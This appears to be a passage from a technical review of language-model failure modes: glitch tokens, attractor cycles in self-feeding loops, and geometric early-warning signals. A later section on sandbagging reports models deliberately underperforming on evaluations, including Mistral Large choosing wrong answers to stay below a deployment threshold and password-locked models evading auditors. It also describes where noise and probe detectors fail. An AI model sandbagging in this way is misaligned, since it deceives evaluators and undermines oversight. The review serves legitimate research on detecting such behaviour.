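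Some of GPT-3's replies contain other glitch strings. When asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", it sometimes wrote "SpaceEngineers" or "?????-?????-". But the prompts for these replies contained a glitch token, so they do not show that other perturbations have the same effect. It is also unclear from the text which tokens GPT-3 used, since it could have written "SpaceEngineers" as two ordinary words without a space. Many of the substitutes were normal tokens, including " newcom", which GPT-3 produced unusually often.

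The most direct test is an informal one in the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's post. A reader let a search program change a tenth of the tokens in a paragraph to make GPT-2 produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" next. The program raised the token's probability above 99%, but only by inserting " SolidGoldMagikarp" into the paragraph so that GPT-2 would copy it. When the reader penalised such repetition, the search never succeeded. The test took about an hour on one small model, and the penalty also made ordinary target words harder to produce, so the result is only suggestive.

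Other perturbations do not seem to involve glitch tokens either. Llama-7B became more likely to output "the" and punctuation when its super weight was removed, and strongly steered models mostly repeated words related to the steering vector. The stray 极 in DeepSeek's code output is a common Chinese character, not an input the model had never learned to read, though it is sometimes called a glitch token.

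Steering against the usual direction of the hidden state could be an exception. If training has pushed the output embeddings of absent tokens away from that direction, reversing the hidden state's component along it would turn their low scores into high ones. For example, if the hidden state has a component of 10 along the usual direction and a token's embedding has a component of −1, this contributes −10 to the token's logit. Changing the hidden state's component to −10 would make the contribution +10. A random vector would rarely do this, because in 4,096 dimensions only about 1/64 of its length typically lies along any given direction. Steering GPT-2 against its average hidden state and counting the glitch tokens in its output would test the idea.

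## Models fed their own output: recurring themes, cycles and recovery after a push

Loops can also form across answers when software feeds each answer back to the model as its next input, such as when a model repeatedly revises its own draft or two copies of it hold a conversation. Each step in these loops is a whole answer instead of a token, and the meaning or form may recur even though the wording changes.

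### Repeated paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each round gave the model only the latest version, yet the texts tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

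They measured the cycle with this score:

score = 1 − average edit distance between versions two rounds apart

Edit distance is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. On a scale where 1 means the two versions are identical, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, so the cycles were approximate. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone does not prove a cycle. Versions two rounds apart resembled each other more than neighbouring versions did, which is better evidence of a cycle.

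The task helps explain why the cycle has length two. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, which rules out a fixed point, and the version before the input is always a valid answer. When the researchers also showed the model that earlier version and asked for something different from both, the cycle length grew to three. Four other reversible tasks, including translation back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

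The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round and when they alternated between four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. The table shows four other attempts to break the cycle, all on whole paragraphs.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
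| 5% of the text replaced with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 5% inserted or deleted each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 5% of the words swapped each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The edits themselves may account for some of the drop, because two versions with separate 5% edits can differ by about 10% even if the model's own text cycles perfectly. The procedure also favoured cycles, because in each round the model wrote ten candidates and the software kept the most probable one. Keeping a random candidate instead weakened the cycle.

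Whether a text settles when a model is repeatedly fed its own output depends on the instruction as well as the model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing drew texts towards a stable region of meaning, while repeated negation produced no stable structure.

### Conversations between copies of one model

A 2026 survey on LessWrong, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, let two copies of a model talk for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss whatever they wanted. Each model tended towards its own kind of conversation. GPT-5.2 designed systems and procedures and kept refining them. When told to discuss climbing, its copies ended up repeating that climbing grades are local. Grok drifted into word salad. When one copy of Grok played a human user who wanted help with a spreadsheet,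 the conversation became a stream of capitalised slogans about fantasy football, video games and beer. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often. Its copies discussed self-awareness, said goodbye and exchanged empty messages.

OLMo is a family of open models whose developers also publish intermediate training checkpoints. Its conversations with itself had no single theme. Some ended in farewell loops, in which the two copies kept wishing each other peace with new images of harbours, tides and stars. In others, the copies repeated whole messages word for word.

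These habits changed between training checkpoints. Early in fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo repeated lists of safety policies followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000 of this stage, every conversation became an exact two-message cycle. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, brought back varied content such as programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and biology, but by step 2,300, four of five conversations had become meditative fragments about listening and waiting.

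A commenter on the survey measured exact repetition by compressing the transcripts. A higher compression ratio means the file shrank more, usually because it contained more repeated text.

| OLMo 3 32B Think | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 (four runs) | 17.0 to 53.7 |
| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 (three runs) | 23.3 to 40.3 |
| Fine-tuning, step 10,790 (two runs) | 20.5 to 30.4 |
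| After preference training | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100 to 750 | 14.6 to 17.3 |
| Released model | 17.3 |

The compression ratios support the finding that verbatim loops were most common during fine-tuning, although runs of the same checkpoint differed greatly. GPT-5.2's ratios were only 10.9 and 11.8. Compression mainly detects repeated strings, so it would miss a theme repeated in different words.

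The survey's author suggests that long, unusual conversations weaken the effects of a model's chat training and bring back the behaviour of the base model. The OLMo results fit this only partly. OLMo's early loops consisted of phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal desires", which chat training teaches, and the meditative style appeared late in training.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay from 2025, proposes that each answer has a bias too small to notice, which grows as the model builds on its own output. If each turn strengthened the bias by 10%, for example, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This could explain why a model moves towards a theme, but not why it would return to that theme after a disturbance. Some readers of the survey had wondered whether recurring themes reflect what a model would prefer to discuss, but under this explanation they need not.

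### Model-specific and shared destinations

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied the same question with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning and style. Conversations between copies of one model started in a shared region and moved towards an area typical of that model. This also happened when the models were not assigned sides. Repeats of selected debates ended in similar areas.

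Their separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the score works out as

score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between the two centres) / own spread

It therefore exceeds 1 even when two models' regions coincide. The repeated runs are better evidence that the destinations are real.

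When two different models talk to each other, each is under a constant push from its partner. On average, the final messages of the paired models were 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual destination, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. The models also moved off the straight line between the two destinations, by about 80% of its length, so they did not simply meet in the middle. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Because the partner was present until the end, the experiment does not show whether a model would return to its usual destination once left alone.

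Several models end up on the same themes. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a pattern known as "spiritual bliss". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases as the judge, which could have affected the results.

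### Disturbing a settled loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested whether settled loops resist a push. GPT-4o-mini wrote 30 short passages in a row under one of three update rules:

- Append: the software adds each passage to the text so far, and the model continues the whole.
- Replace: the model sees only its latest passage, which it paraphrases or else summarises and negates.
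- Dialogue: the software adds each passage to a transcript as the next turn of one of two speakers.

In the main experiment, the model continued a text under the append rule and could see only the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens from a late stage of another run. He converted the last 4,000 characters at each step into a vector and grouped the vectors into 12 clusters. He compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one from the same starting text.

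The random baseline was high. Two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time because the model samples its tokens. Each row of the table is based on 200 runs.

| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over baseline | Changed cluster at once and stayed in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
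| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Kaplanski estimates that about 40 tokens are enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster. This is weak evidence that the loop is easy to redirect, because most of that half would have differed anyway. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens.

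After an insertion of 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs immediately changed cluster. Of these, 32 were still in the new cluster at the end, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 had moved to a third. By this count, 28% of all runs left their original cluster and stayed out of it. Kaplanski also gives 36%, which cannot be right if only 34.5% changed cluster after the insertion. The share that stayed in the new cluster depends on how the clusters are drawn. It was 10% with four clusters and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically.

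The content of the insertion also mattered. In a smaller test with 50 runs per condition, 54% of runs ended in a different cluster when the inserted text came from another run, compared with 24% when it was an off-topic paragraph and 18% when it was random words. Text that did not resemble the loop's own output therefore had little effect. The difference was smaller for GPT-4.1 nano, at 38% for text from another run and 18% for random words.

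### The effect of memory

Kaplanski then let the model see the entire text and tried larger insertions.

| Tokens inserted | Changed cluster at once | Ended outside the original cluster | Ended in the cluster they had moved to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

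The last two columns count only runs that had changed cluster immediately. The dip at 2,000 tokens in the last column mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, so it probably isn't meaningful.

Lasting changes were more common with the full text than with the 12,000-character limit, but the cause is unclear. Kaplanski attributes the difference to the insertion dropping out of the limited loop's text within 10 to 15 steps. But each step adds only about 600 characters, or 8,400 over the remaining 14 steps, so an insertion of up to 400 tokens should still be visible at the end. The limited loop would mainly have lost its oldest text, which should make recovery harder.

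The table also allows a rough test of whether the original cluster is an attractor. If it is, runs should usually return after a small push and seldom after a large one. Subtracting the third column from the second gives the number of runs that changed cluster but ended where they had started. These were 24% of the runs that changed cluster after a 200-token insertion, 22% after 400 tokens and 19% after 3,000. This nearly constant rate suggests that some runs return by chance. The test is not conclusive, because a run that changes cluster after a small push may already have been close to a boundary. The inserted text also stayed in the model's context throughout, and the 3,000-token insertion was longer than everything the loop had produced by step 15.

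### Replacing the text and interrupting a dialogue

In loops that keep only the latest passage, inserted text replaces everything the model had written, so the loop starts again from a new text. These loops at first appeared extremely fragile, with 90% to 98% of runs ending in a different cluster. To separate the effect of this replacement from the model's own response, Kaplanski also showed the model the inserted text for one step without keeping it.

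| Loop | 80 tokens, kept | 80 tokens, shown once | 200 tokens, kept | 200 tokens, shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continue | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappeared when the software did not keep the inserted text. In the append loop, text shown once had little lasting effect, with rates close to the 34.7% baseline. Each figure comes from only 50 runs.

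Dialogues between a curious user and a helpful assistant changed cluster easily. After an off-topic insertion of 20 tokens, 70% of runs were in a different cluster from the undisturbed run, compared with only 58% after an insertion of 400 tokens. Because the effect did not grow with the size of the insertion, it could be mostly random divergence. The 34.7% baseline comes from the append loop, so it cannot show how much of the dialogue result is due to chance. Later insertions had less effect, with 78% of runs in a different cluster after an insertion at step 15 and 52% after one at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as the dialogue becoming more settled, though a later insertion also has less time to change the conversation.

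### Attractors and common destinations

The paraphrasing cycle is the strongest candidate for an attractor. Wang and colleagues edited the text in every round, yet versions two rounds apart still resembled each other. The pull is local, because if someone replaces the sentence with one about another subject, the model paraphrases the new sentence and nothing leads it back to the old one. This is consistent with Kaplanski's clusters, in which paraphrasing loops kept their original topic. Each meaning therefore seems to have its own cycle, though different texts share the tendency to alternate.

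When the model continued a text instead, the clusters reflected style, such as sentimental storytelling or technical instruction, more than subject. The model often ends up in these styles, but the nearly constant return rate gives little reason to call them attractors in the strict sense.

Similarly, repeated self-conversations reach most of their themes and often stay there, but this does not show that a conversation would return to a theme after an interruption. The closest test is a variation in the LessWrong survey that forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks, write code or number its versions. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure, so the ban delayed the usual pattern in that one case. When the prompt also set climbing as the topic, three conversations stayed on climbing and largely avoided the pattern.

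To test directly whether a recurring theme is an attractor, researchers could insert a few unrelated turns into a conversation that has settled on the theme, delete them from the transcript some turns later, and compare the outcome with undisturbed copies. If the theme is an attractor, the disturbed conversations should return to it, and more reliably after a short interruption than after a long one.

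## Reading hidden state from failures: early warnings, geometric measures and noise tests

A failure is easy to see in the text, but the same text can have several causes. An endless loop can start from a very probable sentence, a prompt that already contains repeated text, or a strong steering vector. A Thai letter in an English answer can come from the network or from the software that serves it. Text also carries little information about the hidden state that produced it. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary conveys at most 15.6 bits, while the hidden state behind it has 768 numbers. In a settled loop, each new token is almost certain, so it adds almost no information.

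Researchers who run a model themselves can also record the probabilities of all possible tokens, read the activations, or change the weights and watch how the model responds.

### What a diagnostic has to do

A diagnostic of a hidden state has to change when the state changes, and it must distinguish that state from other causes of similar output early enough to be useful. A check for unexpected characters can find a stray Thai letter, but it doesn't show whether the letter came from a software error or a tendency in the weights. A Chinese-language feature whose activation rises before the model unintentionally switches to Chinese gives an earlier warning, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

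False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of answers loop, and that a signal catches 95% of these but also appears in 2% of normal answers. In 100,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Answer loops | Answer does not loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| No alarm | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms are correct, or about one in five. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5%. For a small reasoning model that loops in 30% of its answers, 95% of the same signal's alarms would be correct. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. Stopping the answer at every alarm would cut off about four good answers for each loop it stopped, while a mild correction might leave the good answers unharmed.

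### Activations on the way into a loop

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked activations as 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families moved into loops. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to tell repetitive from normal passages using as few MLP neurons as possible. The classifiers needed only 20 to 61 neurons and were right on 96.6% to 98.8% of new passages. On average, three directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these neurons' activations.

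These directions form a map on which each token's activations are a point. In a representative example, the points start among ordinary text, move towards the area for the lead-in to the repeated phrase, and then stay in the area for established loops. This suggests that the activations begin to move before the loop has settled. But one example cannot show how many normal answers make the same move and then turn back. The classifier's accuracy cannot show this either, because it measures how well the classifier recognises repetition, not how far ahead it can predict it.

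The background of the map shows how dense looping states are compared with normal ones, not the probability of a loop. If looping states are ten times as dense at some point, but only 0.5% of all states belong to loops, a state at that point has about a 5% chance of belonging to one. The density ratio would have to be 199 for that chance to reach 50%.

Steering along these directions increased repetition in every model tested, although in several cases it levelled off or dipped slightly at high steering strengths. A detector based on the directions might need adjusting after further training. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on examples turned them by 26 to 28 degrees on average, while preference training turned them by only 4 to 7. After fine-tuning, the old directions still separated looping from normal states about 94% as well as the new ones, but this fell to 71% after fine-tuning against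 repetition followed by preference training.

### The dimension of a text

A method called correlation dimension needs neither activations nor labelled examples of loops. It uses the probabilities a model gives to every possible next token, so it still requires more than the text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, adapted it from the study of chaotic systems. At each position in a text, they take the logarithms of all the next-token probabilities as one vector. They then count the pairs of positions whose vectors are closer together than some distance ε. The dimension d describes how quickly this count falls as ε shrinks:

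share of pairs closer than ε ∝ εᵈ

Halving ε would halve the share if the vectors lay evenly along a line (d = 1), and would cut it to a quarter if they lay evenly on a flat surface (d = 2). For ordinary prose, d is about 6.5, so halving ε cuts the share by a factor of about 90. In a loop, the vectors keep returning to almost the same points, so a smaller ε removes few pairs and d is low.

When two vectors are close, the model predicts almost the same next word at both positions. Deleting the text between them would often have little effect on the continuation. The measure therefore responds to repeated situations as well as repeated words. When the researchers rewrote ten Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, a count of repeated word pairs changed by 29.8% on average, but the dimension changed by only 5.7%.

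Articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy averaged 6.27, compared with 1.83 for obviously repetitive text. For a harder test, GPT-4o wrote normal answers to twenty general questions, along with deliberately repetitive, incoherent and bland ones. The probabilities came from the model Falcon3-10B.

| Kind of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
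| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii consider it an advantage that the dimension falls for all three kinds of bad answer, whereas perplexity falls for some and rises for others. A fall in all three cases helps detect a problem but not identify it. Repetitive and incoherent answers have almost the same dimension, but their perplexities differ by a factor of ten, so using both measures would be more informative. Because GPT-4o wrote these bad answers on request, real failures may score differently. Randomly shuffled text has a dimension above ten, so some kinds of word salad might raise the dimension instead of lowering it.

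Harmless text can also score low. Programming code has a dimension of about 5, well below that of the encyclopedia articles, so a threshold set on prose would produce many false alarms on code. A low dimension can also accompany invented facts. The researchers asked seven models to complete a long list of little-known scholars from one encyclopedia article. The five models for which the article's dimension was below 5 made up names, and the two with values of 6.68 and 8.49 recalled the real ones. The separation is clear, but it comes from a single article.

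Compressing models by storing their weights at low precision changed the average value of the measure by less than 3%. A large drop is therefore unlikely to come from rounding alone, but the measure would also miss mild damage to the weights.

Unlike the fixed-point census by Vera Zúñiga, the dimension describes a model's predictions along one particular text.

### Collapse into a few directions

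In a second paper, *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) measured the dimension while a model was writing. They use "mode collapse" for loops and milder failures, such as reusing a template or circling one idea. In their account, all of these occur when the model's internal state becomes confined to a region with few dimensions.

A toy model shows how such confinement can arise. A point moves around a plane, and at each step a randomly chosen rule pulls it to the left or the right. The choice depends on where the point has been:

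probability of a pull to the right = e^(m/T) / (e^(m/T) + e^(−m/T))

Here m is the point's average horizontal position so far and T is a temperature. If m is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 at a temperature of 2 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5. At high temperatures, the point keeps visiting both sides. Below a critical temperature, a small early bias reinforces itself until the point stays on one side. Shrinking m by 0.01% at each step prevented this. The toy model isn't derived from a transformer, but in both the model and text generation, past choices shift the probabilities of future ones.

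In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base continued the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on Heidegger. In one run, entropy fluctuated long before any loop, and the share of distinct word pairs fell only once the repetition was obvious. The dimension stayed steady during normal writing and dropped sharply at the collapse. It was therefore a clearer signal than entropy and an earlier one than the share of distinct word pairs, but it did not predict the collapse.

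The way the dimension is calculated probably limits how early it can respond to repetition. Two copies of a 25-token sentence add only 25 nearly identical pairs to the roughly 550,000 pairs in a text of 1,050 tokens. It may take several more copies to change the overall count noticeably.

The researchers also tested whether collapse is just a loss of uncertainty. They adjusted the temperature at every step to hold the entropy constant, but the model still collapsed when that entropy was too low. With ordinary decoding, the model usually collapsed at an entropy near 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. A model can evidently remain uncertain about each word while the text as a whole repeats itself.

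Their remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, changes the value vectors that attention has stored for earlier tokens. It looks for directions along which these vectors change unusually slowly. For each direction, it calculates the persistence λ:

λ = covariance between consecutive values / variance of the values

If a token's influence fades at a constant rate, 82% of it remains after 20 tokens when λ is 0.99, but only 1% when λ is 0.8. The software weakens the directions with λ above 0.8 and leaves the others alone, so that moderately persistent properties, such as topic and style, can continue. It does not alter the keys, because that would change which tokens the model attends to.

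Without the remedy, the highest λ stayed close to 1 in most layers, so a high value alone would be a poor warning. A more specific change appeared as collapse began, when the highest value in some layers rose further and the second-highest quickly fell towards zero, leaving one direction dominant.

| Setting | Runs that did not collapse, ordinary decoding | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, 1,000 tokens | 8% | 56% |
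| Entropy held at 1 nat, 1,000 tokens | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1, 4,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |

Weakening randomly chosen directions by the same amount worked less well, which supports the idea that the persistent directions help cause the collapse. But the score is partly circular, because the remedy aims to keep the internal state from narrowing and a run counted as collapsed if its dimension fell to 8 or below. That threshold is higher than the average of about 6.5 for encyclopedia text in the 2025 paper, so the two papers' values are probably on different scales.

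Two language models graded the texts that had not collapsed, and their scores showed no clear difference in quality between the remedy and ordinary decoding. For texts of 1,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini gave both methods more than 6 for coherence but only 2.2 to 2.5 for progress, so a text can keep a high dimension while making little progress.

### Adding noise to find hidden ability

Perturbing a model can also help test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A model might sandbag because someone has trained it to, or because it has read that a high score would prevent its release. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt sandbagging before they damage the underlying ability.

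The researchers added random noise to the weights at 100 strengths, using five random seeds, and recorded the best score across all strengths. The improvement ratio is that score divided by the score without noise. Most of the sandbagging models had simply been instructed to answer badly. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Ratio when trying to do well | Ratio when sandbagging |
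|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge | 1.03 | 1.56 |

The honest ratios are slightly above 1 partly because the method keeps the best of many attempts, some of which do well by chance. A classifier using only the ratio identified sandbagging correctly in 96.2% of cases when tested on models left out of its training.

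The largest ratio is less impressive than it looks because Phi-3-medium must have started below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would have given a ratio above 2.5 without restoring any knowledge. Almost any disturbance will make a sandbagging model that scores below chance look better.

Mistral Large had to work out answers to mathematics problems, so guessing cannot explain its result. It was instructed to perform as well as possible, but then came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly without noise, and 100% in the two best noisy versions. Without noise, it sometimes mentioned the threshold in its written reasoning and deliberately chose a wrong answer. The two noisy versions that scored 100% did not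 mention the note.

A later test was much less favourable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team used transcripts, prompts and activations to judge the models and got only one of the five right. It got two right after it was allowed to train them.

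The researchers ran the noise test after this exercise, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. If both sets of ratios are normally distributed with the reported standard deviations (0.116 and 0.076), a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the underperforming cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Scores also rose in many tests where the password had already unlocked the model's full ability.

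Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can reveal tasks on which a model could do better, but not whether it is holding back deliberately. The effect was also much weaker in the trained models than in models instructed to answer badly, where the ratio was typically about 2. One of the trained models, Cedar, had learned to imitate the probabilities of a genuinely weaker model. Perhaps noise disrupts an instruction more easily than behaviour trained into the weights.

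Access to activations helped detect sandbagging in this exercise, but not reliably. Reading Cedar's answers did not reveal that it was sandbagging, while probes, which look for a direction associated with deception, correctly flagged it on many tests. The probes missed the other sandbagging model, Oak, which held back only on a hacking test. They also falsely flagged a harmless model when it used double negatives. Sparse-autoencoder features can also mislead. In the original Llama 3.3 70B, the most active feature during the tests was labelled as refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything.

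Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. It was therefore more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Comparisons of activations also need to control for differences in the prompt text. *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found simpler attention patterns when a prompt began with a warning meant to induce sandbagging. But the clean prompts had no added text in place of the warning, and several of the models, such as BERT, do not normally write answers. The simpler patterns may therefore reflect the longer prompt rather than underperformance.

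### Asking a model about its own state

If a model could report changes in its own activations, people without access to those activations could ask it about them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude models for this ability in 2025. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he applied a steering vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" while the model answered.

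A model steered towards a word will often mention it, and can then notice the word in its own text without any access to its activations. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word, and then named it correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

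When the vector was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Above that, the concept dominated the output. With "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and at still higher strengths the text was often garbled. A vector can be strong enough to ruin the answer meant to report it. Sometimes the concept affected the text without the model reporting it, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

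Reports were much less specific when the prompt did not explain the experiment. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection seemed to describe the concept. Random vectors also led to fewer reports than concept vectors, producing 9 in 100 trials at a length equivalent to strength 8.

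*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the highest rates at any layer, averaged over several strengths and counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

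When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models could detect the content of the vector, their wrong answers would tend to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without identifying it, and then guess.

Two further results suggest that the correct names come largely from ordinary steering during the answer. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers switched the vector off before the model began to answer, it reported an injection almost as often, but it gave the right word much less often for vectors in the middle and late layers.

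Some "yes" answers do not reflect detection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to report one in itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a real signal probably remains. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign that an injection makes the model say yes to any question, but some of the 53.9% may reflect a tendency to say yes to prompts worded like this one. Coherence also fell as the injection strength increased, so the detection rates for some settings may describe only the minority of answers that stayed coherent.

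*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed earlier text, so the steering vector could not act directly on the reply. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept can persist in the stored keys and values, but point out that this information may raise the concept's probability without the model recognising that the concept was injected.

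A model's activations can contain information that its answer does not. Lederman and Mahowald converted each layer's hidden states into scores for "yes" and "no" in trials where the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and the late layers then suppressed it. On unrelated questions with an obvious "no" answer, an injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

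Training can bring more of this signal into the model's answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with 71.2% of concepts named correctly and no false alarms. The concepts were new to the model, but researchers still injected the vectors. Self-reports that work for injected vectors would need separate testing on states that arise without injection, such as when the model is about to enter a loop.
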